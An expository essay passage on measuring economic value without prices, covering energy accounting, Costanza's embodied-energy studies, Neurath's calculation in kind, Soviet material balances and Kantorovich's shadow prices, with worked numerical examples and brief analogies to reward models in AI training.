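The plant wastes energy by the last measure. The federal analysts saw no reason to count the unrecovered shale, because nobody had a better way to use it. That is sensible, but it depends on what else people could do with the shale, which is an economic question. The first ratio has a different weakness, since a company could raise it without limit by running the plant on its own oil.

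Energy analysts also had to decide how much energy to count for steel, pumps and labour. The federal team multiplied the dollar cost of equipment, non-fuel materials and workers by 50,000 British thermal units (Btu) per dollar. One Btu is about 1,055 joules. A million-dollar pump and a million dollars in wages each counted as 50 billion Btu. This is Owen's method with Btu in place of hours. The unit is physical, but the exchange rates for everything except fuel and electricity come from the market.

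Energy counts were most useful where prices were distorted. Federal price controls kept natural gas cheap, so a company might profit by pumping gas into an oil field to recover oil that contained less energy than the gas. An energy count shows this loss. The federal analysts instead proposed valuing the gas at a corrected price, which they suggested estimating from the prices of competing fuels with the same energy content.

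Most people who worked on net energy knew its limits. The 1978 handbook *Net Energy Analysis* warns that treating all energy as equal hides the purpose of a power station, which is to turn a less useful form of energy into a more useful one. The economist David Huettner went further in *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations* (1976), concluding that the weights net energy analysis produced gave decision makers little useful information. He agreed with the energy analysts that nature's services deserved a positive value, but thought ordinary economics could include them.

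### Embodied energy and dollars

The ecologist Robert Costanza claimed in *Science* in 1980 that the energy embodied in goods closely tracks their prices. Embodied energy is the energy used to make something, directly and indirectly, so for a car it includes the energy used to make its steel.

Costanza's later account, *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, explains why energy might have this special role. Labour, machines and farmland all need one another, so none of them is the ultimate input. The Earth as a whole takes in almost nothing but sunlight. If everything else is made with energy, energy is the one input that all the others depend on.

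He tested the idea on a table of the US economy divided into 87 sectors. For each sector *j*, leaving aside firms that make several products, the calculation is

ε_j X_j = E_j + ε_1 U_1j + ε_2 U_2j + … + ε_n U_nj

where X_j is the sector's output in dollars, E_j the energy it uses directly, U_ij the dollars it spends on the products of sector *i*, and ε_j the energy embodied in each dollar of its output. These are the labour equations of the last section with energy in place of hours and, importantly, with dollars in place of physical quantities. If energy determined prices, every ε would be the same.

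When Costanza counted households and government as sectors that sell labour and public services, and included solar energy, embodied energy explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in dollar output across sectors. Without those changes, he found almost no correlation. A Cornell report by Lavine and Butler (1982), *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*, found a similar fit of 92% to 99% using sunlight as the measure.

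Several critics, including Huettner, thought the method itself produced the result. Every sector pays wages, typically 30% to 50% of its costs. Suppose that, excluding labour, a dollar of one good embodies 20 units of energy and a dollar of another embodies 100. Suppose also that wages make up half the price of each, and that each dollar of wages adds 80 units for the energy workers use to heat their homes and drive their cars. Both goods gain 40 units, bringing them to 60 and 140. The ratio between them falls from 5 to 2.3 without any new information about how either is made.

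One of the critics, Robert Herendeen, then joined Costanza to test this. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, left out sunlight and reran the calculation for 1967 with several invented patterns of wages. R² is the share of the variation in dollar output that embodied energy explains:

| Wages in each sector | R² |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.394 |
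| Actual | 0.866 |
| A fixed share of value added | 0.832 |
| A fixed share of all inputs | 0.457 |
| Reversed, so that high-wage sectors pay little | 0.013 |

The simple version of the objection, that any large common input would produce the correlation, fails because a fixed share of all inputs did little to produce it.

A subtler version survives. Suppose every ε really did equal the same number e. The equation then reduces to

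E_j = e × (X_j − U_1j − U_2j − … − U_nj)

The bracket is what a sector has left after paying for everything it buys. Once wages and taxes count as purchases, only property income (profits, rent and interest) remains. Embodied energy is exactly proportional to dollar output when each sector's direct energy use is proportional to its property income, and in the American data the two were fairly well correlated. The other costs, which make up most of the total, enter the calculation in dollars, so the energy accounts reproduce market prices partly because they already include them.

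The fit was also looser than the headline figures suggest. A large sector buys and sells more of everything, which raises both its embodied energy and its dollar value. Adding households and government, which are both very large, to the comparison raised the 1967 figure from 0.866 to 0.984. Embodied energy per dollar still varied widely, from about 31,000 Btu in real estate to 530,000 in paving materials. A planner who priced goods by embodied energy would have made a dollar's worth of paving materials cost as much as $17 worth of real estate.

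Costanza and Herendeen claimed only that the relationship holds for large aggregates, and compared it to the gas laws, which describe a container of gas but not a single molecule. A unit of account has to work for single decisions, such as whether to make a part from steel or aluminium. By analogy, reward models may well have the same weakness, though the energy studies did not test this. A model's scores can match people's judgments on thousands of ordinary answers and still be wrong about the unusual one that training produces. Goodhart's law is another reason for caution. If a government paid firms for embodied energy, they could earn more by wasting energy, for example by leaving furnace doors open.

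Costanza later softened his interpretation. He now prefers the term "energy cost" to "energy value" and says that neither embodied energy nor GDP fully measures what contributes to human well-being.

### The same energy, a different cost

Even the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had brought thermodynamics into economics, attacked what he called the "energetic" dogma, the view that only energy matters, in *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979). He replied that "matter matters, too".

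Suppose two water filters work equally well and each takes 50 kilowatt-hours to make. Filter A is made of steel and plastic. Filter B contains a gram of platinum, and its 50 kilowatt-hours include the energy for mining it. The amount of platinum that reaches the market each year is limited, and doctors need some of it for cancer drugs.

The two filters come out equal in an energy count. If an engineer then trims filter B to 49 kilowatt-hours, B has the lower count, and a planner who minimises energy will put platinum into every filter to save one kilowatt-hour per filter. This is wrong if a gram of platinum is worth even slightly more than one kilowatt-hour on top of the energy used to mine it. Charging B for the next gram, which is harder to mine, as Cottrell and Cockshott proposed to do in labour accounts, helps only as long as more energy will yield more platinum.

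Rare skill raises the same problem. Scott put the power of the human body at a tenth of a horsepower, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours over eight hours. By that measure, a surgeon's day equals a ditch-digger's, and Technocracy's accounts would have left out the labor of both. Costanza's method does assign more energy to the surgeon's time, but only because it counts energy per dollar of wages, about 80,000 Btu in 1967. A surgeon who earns ten times as much as the ditch-digger therefore "embodies" ten times the energy, so the energy figure reflects the scarcity of the surgeon's skill only because the wage already does.

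### Musk's mass and energy

On 13 February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, revived the idea in reply to a post that imagined the company building solar-powered AI computers in orbit, starting at 100 gigawatts and reaching 16 million terawatts within thirty years (Sen, *In Musk We Trust?*, 2026). Musk wrote that this system would use "just mass and energy" as currency instead of dollars. He had already called energy the real currency in a 2011 talk, and he has used the conservation argument to praise Bitcoin, saying that governments can't fake the energy behind it.

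In June Musk gave a different reason. He expects AI and robots to make so much that they run out of things to do for people (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). Output would outgrow the supply of money, prices would fall, and eventually nobody would need currency. Technocrats also combined an energy unit with a promise of abundance. But falling prices only mean that each dollar buys more, and someone who wants to build millions of terawatts of computers still has to decide where the aluminium should go.

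Musk's February version also names two quantities, mass and energy, so it needs an exchange rate between them, and measuring them doesn't provide one. Suppose two satellites do the same computing. One has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and takes 5 million kilowatt-hours to build and launch. The other has a mass of 800 kilograms and takes 7 million. The lighter one saves 200 kilograms but takes 2 million more kilowatt-hours, so it is the better choice only if saving a kilogram is worth more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

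Einstein's E = mc² gives a rate for converting mass to energy, but it doesn't help compare the satellites. At about 25 billion kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the lighter satellite would be the clear choice, but nobody can turn a satellite into energy at that rate. The formula also gives a kilogram of gravel the same worth as a kilogram of platinum. Builders who care about the difference would have to list platinum, aluminium and silicon separately, and would then have no common unit.

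## Planning in physical quantities without a common unit

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought that planners should work from such lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he studied the Balkan wars and came to see a war economy as running on physical supplies instead of money. In 1919 the short-lived socialist government of Bavaria put him in charge of its Central Planning Office. The Bavarian Soviet Republic fell that May, and Neurath also lost his teaching post at Heidelberg.

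### Choosing between whole plans

Neurath sets out the method most fully in a 1925 essay, included in the posthumous collection *Economic Writings* (2004). It starts with a farmer who lives alone and has to divide his time between growing grain and draining a swamp that breeds malaria. If he grows more grain, he eats better but is ill more often. He can choose by imagining each way of life and deciding which he prefers, without working out how many sacks of grain avoiding a fever is worth. Neurath thought people could rank ways of life like this, but couldn't say that one was twice as good as another.

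With two farmers, a ranking may not be enough. Suppose a planner has to choose between measures I and II, which affect farmers A and B differently, and can rank all four of the resulting lives. (Neurath knew that many people would doubt even this.)

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A under I | B under II | B under I | A under II |
| Case 2 | A under I | B under II | A under II | B under I |

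In case 1, measure I is better for the pair. The better-off farmer under I does better than the better-off farmer under II, and the same goes for the worse-off farmers. In case 2, measure I produces both the best life and the worst. To add up the effects, the planner would have to know whether the gap between the best life and the second-best is larger than the gap between the third-best and the worst, and a ranking doesn't contain that information. Neurath had in mind a practical case in which raising farm workers' wages might lower metalworkers' wages.

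He concluded that society should compare whole plans. Each plan would list the country's stocks at the start, how people would live (their homes, food, schooling, leisure, illness and hours of work) and the stocks left at the end. A parliament or some other body would then choose from a few plans. The quantities would not have to be combined into one total, just as someone designing a fortress counts stones, workers and floor space exactly but doesn't subtract the stones from the floor space to judge the design.

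Without a common unit, a factory's own accounts can't show whether it is run well. A factory might double its output through excellent engineering and still waste its effort if another factory can't make enough of the part that goes with its product. Neurath thought planners could judge a way of running a factory only by asking which overall plan it fitted into.

Mises later dismissed calculation in kind in *Human Action* because nobody can add quantities of different kinds. Neurath agreed, but he noticed that Mises also made judgements without prices. Mises had condemned the Dutch East India Company for destroying coffee to keep its price high. The company profited from this, so Mises must have had some idea of wealth other than money. Neurath asked why Mises should apply that idea only to monopolies. This is a fair point, although it is much easier to see that destroying coffee is wasteful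 than to see which of two ways of making steel is more wasteful.

The philosophers John O'Neill and Thomas Uebel have revived Neurath's case. They stress that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common unit measures them all. In his introduction to Neurath's writings, Uebel describes economic decisions as judgement calls between sets of measures that share no unit. O'Neill accuses Mises of an "algorithmic" view of reason, in which a choice is rational only if a mechanical rule applied to a single unit produces it. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, thinks this is unfair, because Mises accepted that some things without a price, such as natural beauty, must still count in a decision. Mises and Neurath's defenders both leave the choice of ends to judgement, but they disagree about whether people can choose between materials and machines without a common unit.

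Even without a common unit, every choice implies something about the exchange rate between goods. When the village in the earlier example picks plan B, it acts as if a coat were worth at least 6⅔ loaves. But that is only a lower limit, and the village may choose differently next year if bread is scarce. It also didn't need to know the rate before choosing.

The Russian agricultural economist Alexander Chayanov worked on the narrower problem of telling a well-run farm from a badly run one without prices. His 1921 system, which *Calculating without money* compares with Neurath's, scored enterprises against norms. Suppose the norm for a tonne of rye is 40 hours of work and 100 kilograms of seed, and a farm uses 36 hours and 110 kilograms. The farm beats the work norm by 10% and misses the seed norm by 10%. An office that wants to give it a single grade needs an exchange rate between work and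 seed. Even a farm that beats both norms may be growing rye that nobody needs.

### Balancing in rounds

Soviet planners faced the problem across a whole country. For each important good, officials at Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, drew up a material balance that compared output, stocks and imports with planned deliveries to industry, households, the army and foreign buyers. If planned deliveries exceeded supply, the officials had to increase supply or cut deliveries.

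*Aggregation for Material Balances* (Manove and Weitzman, 1978) gives a simplified model of this kind of planning. Planners first guess an output target for every industry. Each industry calculates the inputs it would need and orders them from its suppliers. Each supplier adds these orders to the final demand for its product, meaning the amount people want for purposes other than making more goods. The total becomes the supplier's target for the next round, and the process continues without anyone needing to know the whole economy's input requirements.

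Take an economy with only two goods, steel and coal, and with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.4 of coal. Each tonne of coal uses up 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.1 of coal. Final demand is 60 tonnes of each. A consistent plan has to satisfy

steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × coal + 60

coal = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × coal + 60

The solution is 120 tonnes of each. Planners who begin with the final demand of 60 get there gradually:

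| Target for each good | Used up in production | Left for final demand | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 105 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 7.5 |
| 112.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 3.75 |
| 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Every round halves the shortage. Manove and Weitzman prove that the targets approach the consistent plan if the economy can produce more than it uses up, but the speed depends on the economy and the first guess.

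If planners run out of time at 105, somebody goes without 7.5 tonnes of each good. Suppose the army was due 40 of the 60 tonnes, households were due 20, and the army has priority. Households then get 12.5 tonnes, so an overall shortage of one-eighth becomes a cut of three-eighths for them. Soviet planners dealt with shortages similarly. Lin's *Material Balances* explains that they rarely raised the prices of scarce goods and instead restricted supplies to low-priority sectors, typically those closest to consumers. Reserves also absorbed some of the errors.

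Planners could also tell factories to manage with fewer inputs, import more, or order more output. Only ordering more output made new demands on domestic suppliers, which gave busy planners a reason to avoid it. When they did raise a factory's target, they usually adjusted the targets of its direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016).

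In the example, suppose the final demand for steel rises by 10 tonnes. Making that steel takes another 2 tonnes of steel and 4 of coal, so planners who count only these direct inputs raise the targets by 12 tonnes of steel and 4 of coal. But making the inputs also takes steel and coal, and the full increase needed is 15 tonnes of steel and about 6.7 of coal. The plan is therefore short of both, though no single factory caused the shortage.

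In simulation, a few more rounds would have solved most of this. Manove and Weitzman simulated the process with Soviet data from 1966, grouped into 19 sectors, starting from 20 randomly varied first drafts. On average, 22% of the initial imbalance remained after one round, 3.5% after two and less than 1% after three. But they assumed that every industry knew its input needs and reported them truthfully.

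### Millions of goods, thousands of balances

The Soviet economy had about 12 million identifiable goods, but an annual plan contained balances for fewer than 30,000 of them, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017). Said writes that planners often limited themselves to about 10,000 goods. They left out the rest or lumped them together. A factory could therefore stand idle for months because it lacked a minor part that appeared in no balance.

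Lumping goods together hid other shortages. If planners balanced men's footwear as a single item, shops could run out of work boots while casual shoes piled up. Steel tubes came in thousands of types, which planners added up in tonnes. Supply and demand could match in total tonnage while thin tubes were always scarce. (The way tonnage targets encouraged factories to make heavy tubes is a separate problem with success indicators.)

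So planners still needed a common unit within each balance. Adding thick and thin tubes in tonnes treats a tonne of one as equal to a tonne of the other. Manove and Weitzman point out that planners could add oil and coal together as "fuel" by weight, volume, heat content or market value, and these would give different totals.

Even making a plan consistent requires its own exchange rates between goods. Manove and Weitzman calculated the weights planners should use when scaling a first draft up or down so that later rounds remove its imbalances as quickly as possible. They found that a rouble's worth of metals should count about 4.6 times as much as a rouble's worth of farm produce. Errors in goods that pass through many industries take more rounds to correct, because those goods set off long chains of further orders. These weights are meant only for removing imbalances and would be a poor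 guide to what people want.

Soviet officials also used the balances alongside the rouble. *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* describes a national balance for 1923/24 in which Soviet statisticians refused to calculate a national profit. They argued that a private firm exists to make a profit but a country does not, so they would only record how the country produced and distributed physical goods. Yet they valued those goods at market prices. Under Stalin, planners drew up balances of labour and finance as well as materials, and the Ministry of Finance shared the work with Gosplan, as Gregory describes in *The Dictator's Orders*.

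### What the archives show

*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs how planning worked in the 1930s from the files of the government and its ministries. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set investment in roubles and a few totals, such as freight and grain collections. For the last quarter of 1936, it set industrial output at 19.7 billion roubles. It left most of the physical detail to specialists, of whom Gosplan had about 700 in the mid-1930s and individual ministries had between 1,000 and 8,000.

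Preparation of the annual plan began in June or July. A ministry sent draft targets to its branches, collected their replies and revised the targets, completing roughly two drafts before the year began in January. Many factories still had no final plan by March. In 1937 the main administration for metals approved most of its factories' plans for that year in August and September. Until then, the factories worked from preliminary agreements, which any superior could change.

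Two rounds would have removed over 96% of the imbalance in Manove and Weitzman's simulation, but in the ministries' actual drafts every target was open to bargaining. Managers asked for more inputs than they needed and understated what they could produce. The head of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their output plans for years on 40% to 50% of the supplies they had asked for. His supply director said he would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then swap the amounts the next quarter and "see what happens".

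The planners needed better figures more than they needed more arithmetic. Suppose that in the two-good example a tonne of steel needs 0.2 tonnes of coal, but the planner doesn't know this and uses 0.4. After a hundred rounds of calculation, the plan can be perfectly consistent and still produce too much coal.

Bargaining also took up senior officials' time. In 1935 the Gorky region asked to cut its timber target from 25 million cubic metres to 23 million. The chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and several other officials met to consider the request. They refused it but gave the region 50 more tractors. Each annual or quarterly plan produced thousands of such petitions, and few could have received this much attention.

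This record is damaging to Soviet planning, but it is only partly evidence about Neurath's method. Neurath wanted the people's representatives to choose between plans that described how everyone would live, whereas the Politburo approved a handful of totals and then intervened case by case. The whole Soviet system also used rouble prices set by officials, and managers had incentives to lie that would have remained if Gosplan had switched to another unit. But the limits on how many goods an office can track would apply to any planner who used Neurath's method.

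### Many plans balance

Even with perfect figures and unlimited time, balancing would not have told planners what to produce. Suppose each tonne of steel in the example takes 2 hours of direct work and each tonne of coal takes 3. All of these plans balance:

| Final steel | Final coal | Steel output | Coal output | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| 90 | 30 | 150 | 100 | 600 |
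| 30 | 90 | 90 | 140 | 600 |

A country that needs bridges might prefer the second plan, and one facing a cold winter the third. Counting labour hours doesn't help, because all three plans take 600 hours. Somebody has to decide how much steel is worth giving up for coal.

Wasteful plans can also balance. If the steelworks burn 0.5 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel where 0.4 would do, the planners order more coal, and planned supply matches planned use again. Balancing shows that a plan doesn't require more of any listed good than the economy will have. Any workable plan has to pass this test, but passing it doesn't show whether a better plan exists.

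War makes the choice much easier, because one aim dominates. From 1943 the United States allocated steel, copper and aluminium to war production in physical quantities under its Controlled Materials Plan. Between 1942 and 1944 the Soviet Union built more tanks and aircraft than Germany, although it had lost much of its industry to the German invasion. Allied supplies helped, and Soviet civilians suffered terrible hunger. Both countries also kept using money and prices. Still, these cases are strong evidence that planners can direct key materials by physical quantity when they broadly agree on what matters most.

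A priority list is an extreme set of exchange rates. If tanks come before everything else, no number of ambulances is worth one tank, and the tank factory gets the last kilogram of copper even if a hospital could do far more with it. That may be tolerable for a few years when losing the war would be worse than almost anything. In peacetime, people want decent amounts of many things at once, and strict priority leaves too little for whatever is at the bottom of the list.

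### The trouble with small decisions

Neurath's method works best for large choices between a few options, such as whether to build a dam or drain a marsh. But an economy also involves an enormous number of small choices, and just twenty yes-or-no decisions can be combined into more than a million plans. No parliament could compare them all, so it would have to choose a broad plan and leave the details to thousands of officials and factory managers.

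Those people need some way to coordinate their decisions. Suppose one manager gives up 40 loaves to produce 6 more coats, while another declines to give up 18 loaves for 6 coats. Each decision may look reasonable in its own workshop, but if the managers had made the opposite choices, the country would have had the same number of coats and 22 more loaves. This is a waste whether or not one believes in a universal measure of welfare. The managers would have avoided it if both had used the same exchange rate, anywhere between 3 and 6⅔ loaves per coat.

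Greenwood reads Mises as defending a common unit mainly as an aid for dealing with complexity, and similarly faults Neurath for refusing to look for other ways to make goods at least partly comparable. In *Calculation in Kind and Substantive Rationality* (2018), Uebel, who is sympathetic to Neurath, concedes that calculation in kind can't meet the sociologist Max Weber's standard of "formal" rationality in a complex industrial society, but considers it indispensable for assessment. That seems right, since a parliament can learn more about a plan from a list of its effects on health, housing and leisure than from a single total. A factory manager, however, can't use that list to choose between copper and aluminium.

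Neurath's method could be repaired while keeping its main idea, that representatives choose the broad plan by judgement. The planners would then work out exchange rates that hold for small changes to that plan, and revise them whenever the plan or the supplies change. If the plan calls for a fixed number of homes and hospital beds, a manager needs to know how much labour an extra kilogram of copper would save elsewhere, but not how many homes a hospital bed is worth. Kantorovich's method can supply such rates. Neurath might well have resisted this, because he rejected any single unit for guiding production, but the rates would have given his managers a basis for their decisions.

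AI development offers a loose parallel, although this is an inference and these writers don't discuss it. Developers who have trained three versions of a model can compare them as Neurath would have compared plans, by looking at a long list of test results and deciding which version they prefer. Training is closer to the factory manager's problem, because the algorithm makes too many small adjustments for a committee to deliberate over each one. A vector reward, which keeps several objectives as separate numbers, preserves information for the people who make the final choice. But the algorithm still needs a rule for whether to make an adjustment that leaves answers slightly more accurate and slightly less kind.

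## Market prices and calculated prices

Mises argued in 1920 that only a market in materials and machines could produce the exchange rates that a factory manager needs to choose between copper and aluminium. Two decades later, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found that planners could calculate these rates from the plan itself. Computers can now apply his method to problems with billions of unknowns, but somebody first has to state what the finished goods are worth.

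### From rankings to prices

Like Neurath, Mises began with a farmer who lives alone and can rank his choices, such as keeping more cattle or hunting more, without measuring their value. A second sack of grain is worth less to him than the first, so satisfaction doesn't come in equal units he could count.

Ranking stops being enough when production takes many steps. Mises's example was the choice between generating electricity from a river and opening more coal mines and building plants that get more energy out of the coal. Both projects use up steel, cement, machine time and several kinds of labour, all of which have other uses. Nobody can survey all those uses at a glance, so somebody has to add up the costs in a common unit.

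In a market, trade turns many people's rankings of goods into exchange ratios for cement as well as bread. These ratios also act as a check on how goods are used, because a builder who can't earn back the price of cement learns that other people have better uses for it. Mises thought this required people to trade materials and machines as well as consumer goods, and to use money so that every ratio could be expressed in the same unit.

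Common ownership rules out trade in materials and machines. Mises argued that if the state owns both a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate, no price can form when one delivers coal to the other. Large firms charge their own departments for materials, but he pointed out that they take those charges from markets outside the firm. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) summarize the argument in three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them. Without that market, no prices reflect their scarcity, and without such prices, nobody can tell which technically possible projects are worth carrying out.

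The planners of a proposed railway can list the iron, coal and hours of work it will use and the haulage it will save, but without market prices they can't subtract one list from the other. Mises expected them to rely on a rough guess to decide whether to build it.

The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that only a market can produce prices that reflect scarcity. Mises came close to accepting that such prices could be calculated instead. He granted that a socialist office could value a machine by working out how much less well it could satisfy people's needs without the machine, and denied only that the office could express the result as a price.

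### Knowledge on the spot

Friedrich Hayek conceded in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the problem can be solved in principle. It would be a question of pure logic for somebody who knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. In the solution, any two materials would have to exchange at the same rate in all their uses. The two managers in the last section broke this rule by valuing coats differently, which wasted 22 loaves.

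Hayek objected that nobody has or could have all this knowledge. One person knows that a machine stands idle part of the week, and a shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Such facts are worth money for only a few days. Official statistics also omit them, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may determine whether a part fits a job. The economist Lynne Kiesling adds, in *AI and Economic Calculation*, that much of this knowledge is tacit. A foreman may hear that a lathe is about to fail without being able to describe what he hears.

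A price lets people act on knowledge they don't have. In Hayek's example, either a source of tin has been lost or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises in both cases, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

The tin example also counts against the physical units discussed in the earlier sections. The mine's closure does not change how much labour and energy went into a tonne of tin already in a warehouse, yet people should now use that tin more sparingly. Hayek thought that even a single all-knowing planner would need a numerical index for each resource, and that such an index "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing". He and Kantorovich therefore agreed about the logic of prices but disagreed about whether a planning office could get the figures it needed.

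### Trial and error

Oskar Lange's planning board needs few figures. It only has to track inventories, raising the price of goods that run short and lowering the price of goods that pile up, while each manager combines the posted prices with what he knows about his own factory. This answers part of Hayek's objection as well as Mises's. The American socialist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled that economists of his generation thought Lange had decisively won.

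The board still needs a separate price for everything that differs in a way that matters, or it will miss shortages, as the Soviet balances for steel tubes did. It could post a million prices, but it would then have to keep revising them all.

Lange came to think that computers would remove the difficulty. In the 1960s he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and that the market was a kind of slow, pre-electronic computer. He conceded that some problems would exceed any computer's capacity and that the market would have to be used for those. For long-term investment he trusted neither current market prices nor trial and error, because a large investment changes the conditions that current prices reflect. He wanted planners to calculate future prices instead.

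### Kantorovich's multipliers

The method for doing so came from a problem at a plywood factory. In 1937 engineers asked Kantorovich, then a young professor in Leningrad, how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines, each of which handled some kinds better than others. They wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions.

In *L. V. Kantorovich*, Gardner (1990) describes a factory with two machines that peel two kinds of wood, which I call pine and birch. The first machine can peel 10 units of either. The second can peel 20 units of pine or 40 of birch. If the factory needs equal amounts, it can peel at most 20 units of each, with the first machine working only on pine and the second dividing its time equally. To get one more unit of pine, the factory has to give up two units of birch on the second machine. Pine is therefore worth twice as much as birch in this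 plan, although nobody has bought or sold any. Kantorovich called such values "resolving multipliers", and Western economists call them shadow prices.

He saw that the same reasoning applied to a whole economy, and wrote to Gosplan proposing that it reform its planning prices. Gosplan replied that this was unnecessary. At a railway-carriage plant in Leningrad, his methods halved the scrap from sheet metal. This deprived nearby steelworks of scrap they relied on, and party officials summoned him on suspicion of sabotage. The military got him out of trouble because it needed him for its atomic programme.

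The method is easiest to see in a small linear programme, which is a problem of making a weighted sum as large as possible within limits that are also sums. Suppose a heater takes 1 hour of labour and 2 kilowatt-hours to make, and a blanket takes 1 hour and 1 kilowatt-hour. The workshop has 100 hours and 150 kilowatt-hours. The planners count a heater as worth 3 points and a blanket as worth 2. With x heaters and y blankets, the problem is to

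maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 (labour)

and 2x + y ≤ 150 (energy),

where neither x nor y can be negative. If the workshop makes only heaters, it runs out of energy at 75 of them, worth 225 points. If it makes only blankets, it runs out of labour at 100, worth 200. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses up both resources and scores 250.

With one more hour, the workshop's best plan becomes 49 heaters and 52 blankets, worth 251 points, so the shadow price of an hour is 1 point. One more kilowatt-hour instead allows 51 heaters and 49 blankets, also worth 251 points, so its shadow price is also 1 point. These shadow prices give a number for what Mises described, the loss from doing without a resource.

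Shadow prices also prove that the plan is the best one. The score can be rewritten as

3x + 2y = (x + y) + (2x + y)

and the two brackets can't exceed 100 and 150. No plan can beat 250. Soviet material balances gave planners no such test.

Choosing the prices is itself a linear programme, known as the dual of the first. Call the price of an hour λ and the price of a kilowatt-hour μ. The dual problem is to make the total value of the resources, 100λ + 150μ, as small as possible, while the resources in each product cost at least what the product is worth:

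λ + 2μ ≥ 3 (heater) and λ + μ ≥ 2 (blanket).

The solution is λ = μ = 1, and the total is again 250. The two answers always agree if a best plan exists, a result called the duality theorem. Kantorovich had shown that the prices exist, but Gardner notes that David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published a proof of the theorem in 1951.

Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics with Kantorovich, listed the conditions that a plan and its prices have to meet (*Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, 1975). Every process in use breaks even, and no available process would make a profit. In the workshop, for example, a heater uses 3 points' worth of resources and is worth 3, and a blanket uses 2 and is worth 2. A resource that the plan doesn't use up has a price of zero, and no price is negative.

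With such prices, managers can make small decisions on their own. Suppose an engineer invents a lamp that is worth 5 points and takes 1 hour and 3 kilowatt-hours to make. The hour and the electricity total 4 points at these prices, so the workshop should make the first lamp. The engineer doesn't need to know how many heaters or blankets others plan to make. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, Kantorovich's school argued that a planned economy could successfully delegate decisions to its enterprises only if it had a rational price system like this, including a single interest rate.

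### When the objective changes

The prices depend on how the planners value the finished goods. If they decide that a heater is worth 5 points instead of 3, the best plan is 75 heaters and no blankets, worth 375 points. The workshop now has 25 hours to spare, so another hour is worth nothing. One more kilowatt-hour makes half a heater, so it is worth 2.5 points. The engineer should drop the lamp, because the resources it uses are now worth 7.5 points.

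The table adds two further cases. In all of them the recipes and the available resources stay the same.

| Value of a heater and a blanket | Best plan (heaters, blankets) | Price of an hour | Price of a kilowatt-hour | Cost of a heater ÷ cost of a blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 50, 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 2.5 | 50, 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 and 2 | 75, 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 100 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

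As with the loaf and the coat earlier, a labour count gives the right cost ratio only where labour alone limits output (the last row), and an energy count only where energy alone does (the third row). The plan is the same in the top two rows, yet the value of an hour rises from one kilowatt-hour to four. No fixed physical unit can express these rates, because they depend on what people want as well as on how the workshop makes things.

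Kantorovich sometimes had planners fix the proportions of the products instead of putting a value on each, as in the plywood problem. Fixing proportions also states an objective, and it affects the prices just as much. If the two-machine factory needs nine units of birch for every unit of pine, it should make 45 units of birch and 5 of pine. The first machine then divides its time between the two woods, and a unit of pine is worth one unit of birch instead of two.

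Kantorovich also maintained, perhaps to satisfy the censors, that his prices agreed with the labour theory of value. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, points out that Kantorovich's proof, like the labour equations, works equally well with any other input in place of labour. Kantorovich's method also put a price on land, water and forests, which Soviet planners had treated as free.

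When resources are abundant, all the prices fall to zero. If people want only 30 heaters and 40 blankets, the workshop needs 70 hours and 100 kilowatt-hours, and an extra hour or kilowatt-hour is worth nothing. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) accepts that an economy could in principle reach this point if wants are limited.

Linear programmes assume that the hundredth heater takes as much to make as the first, but many real activities have large fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if it carries one passenger, and half a flight is useless. No general method can efficiently optimise plans that include such activities, and prices may not guide managers to the best plan. Markets also handle these activities badly. Koopmans noted that large-scale production undermines competition, so high fixed costs can leave a market with only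 one airline.

### A thousand years or half an hour

In 2012, Shalizi tried to estimate how long a computer would take to calculate a plan for a whole economy. He started with 12 million quantities, one for each Soviet product. Good commercial software could solve a linear programme of that size in a few minutes, and he generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose.

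For the best general methods of the time, the number of steps grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities. Making the problem a thousand times bigger therefore multiplies the time by

1,000^3.5 ≈ 32 billion.

If the smaller problem takes one second to solve, the larger one takes about a thousand years. Planners couldn't save time by calculating the prices and leaving the quantities to managers, because nobody knew an easier way to find the prices alone. Shalizi expected computers to take about half a century to catch up if they kept improving at their usual rate.

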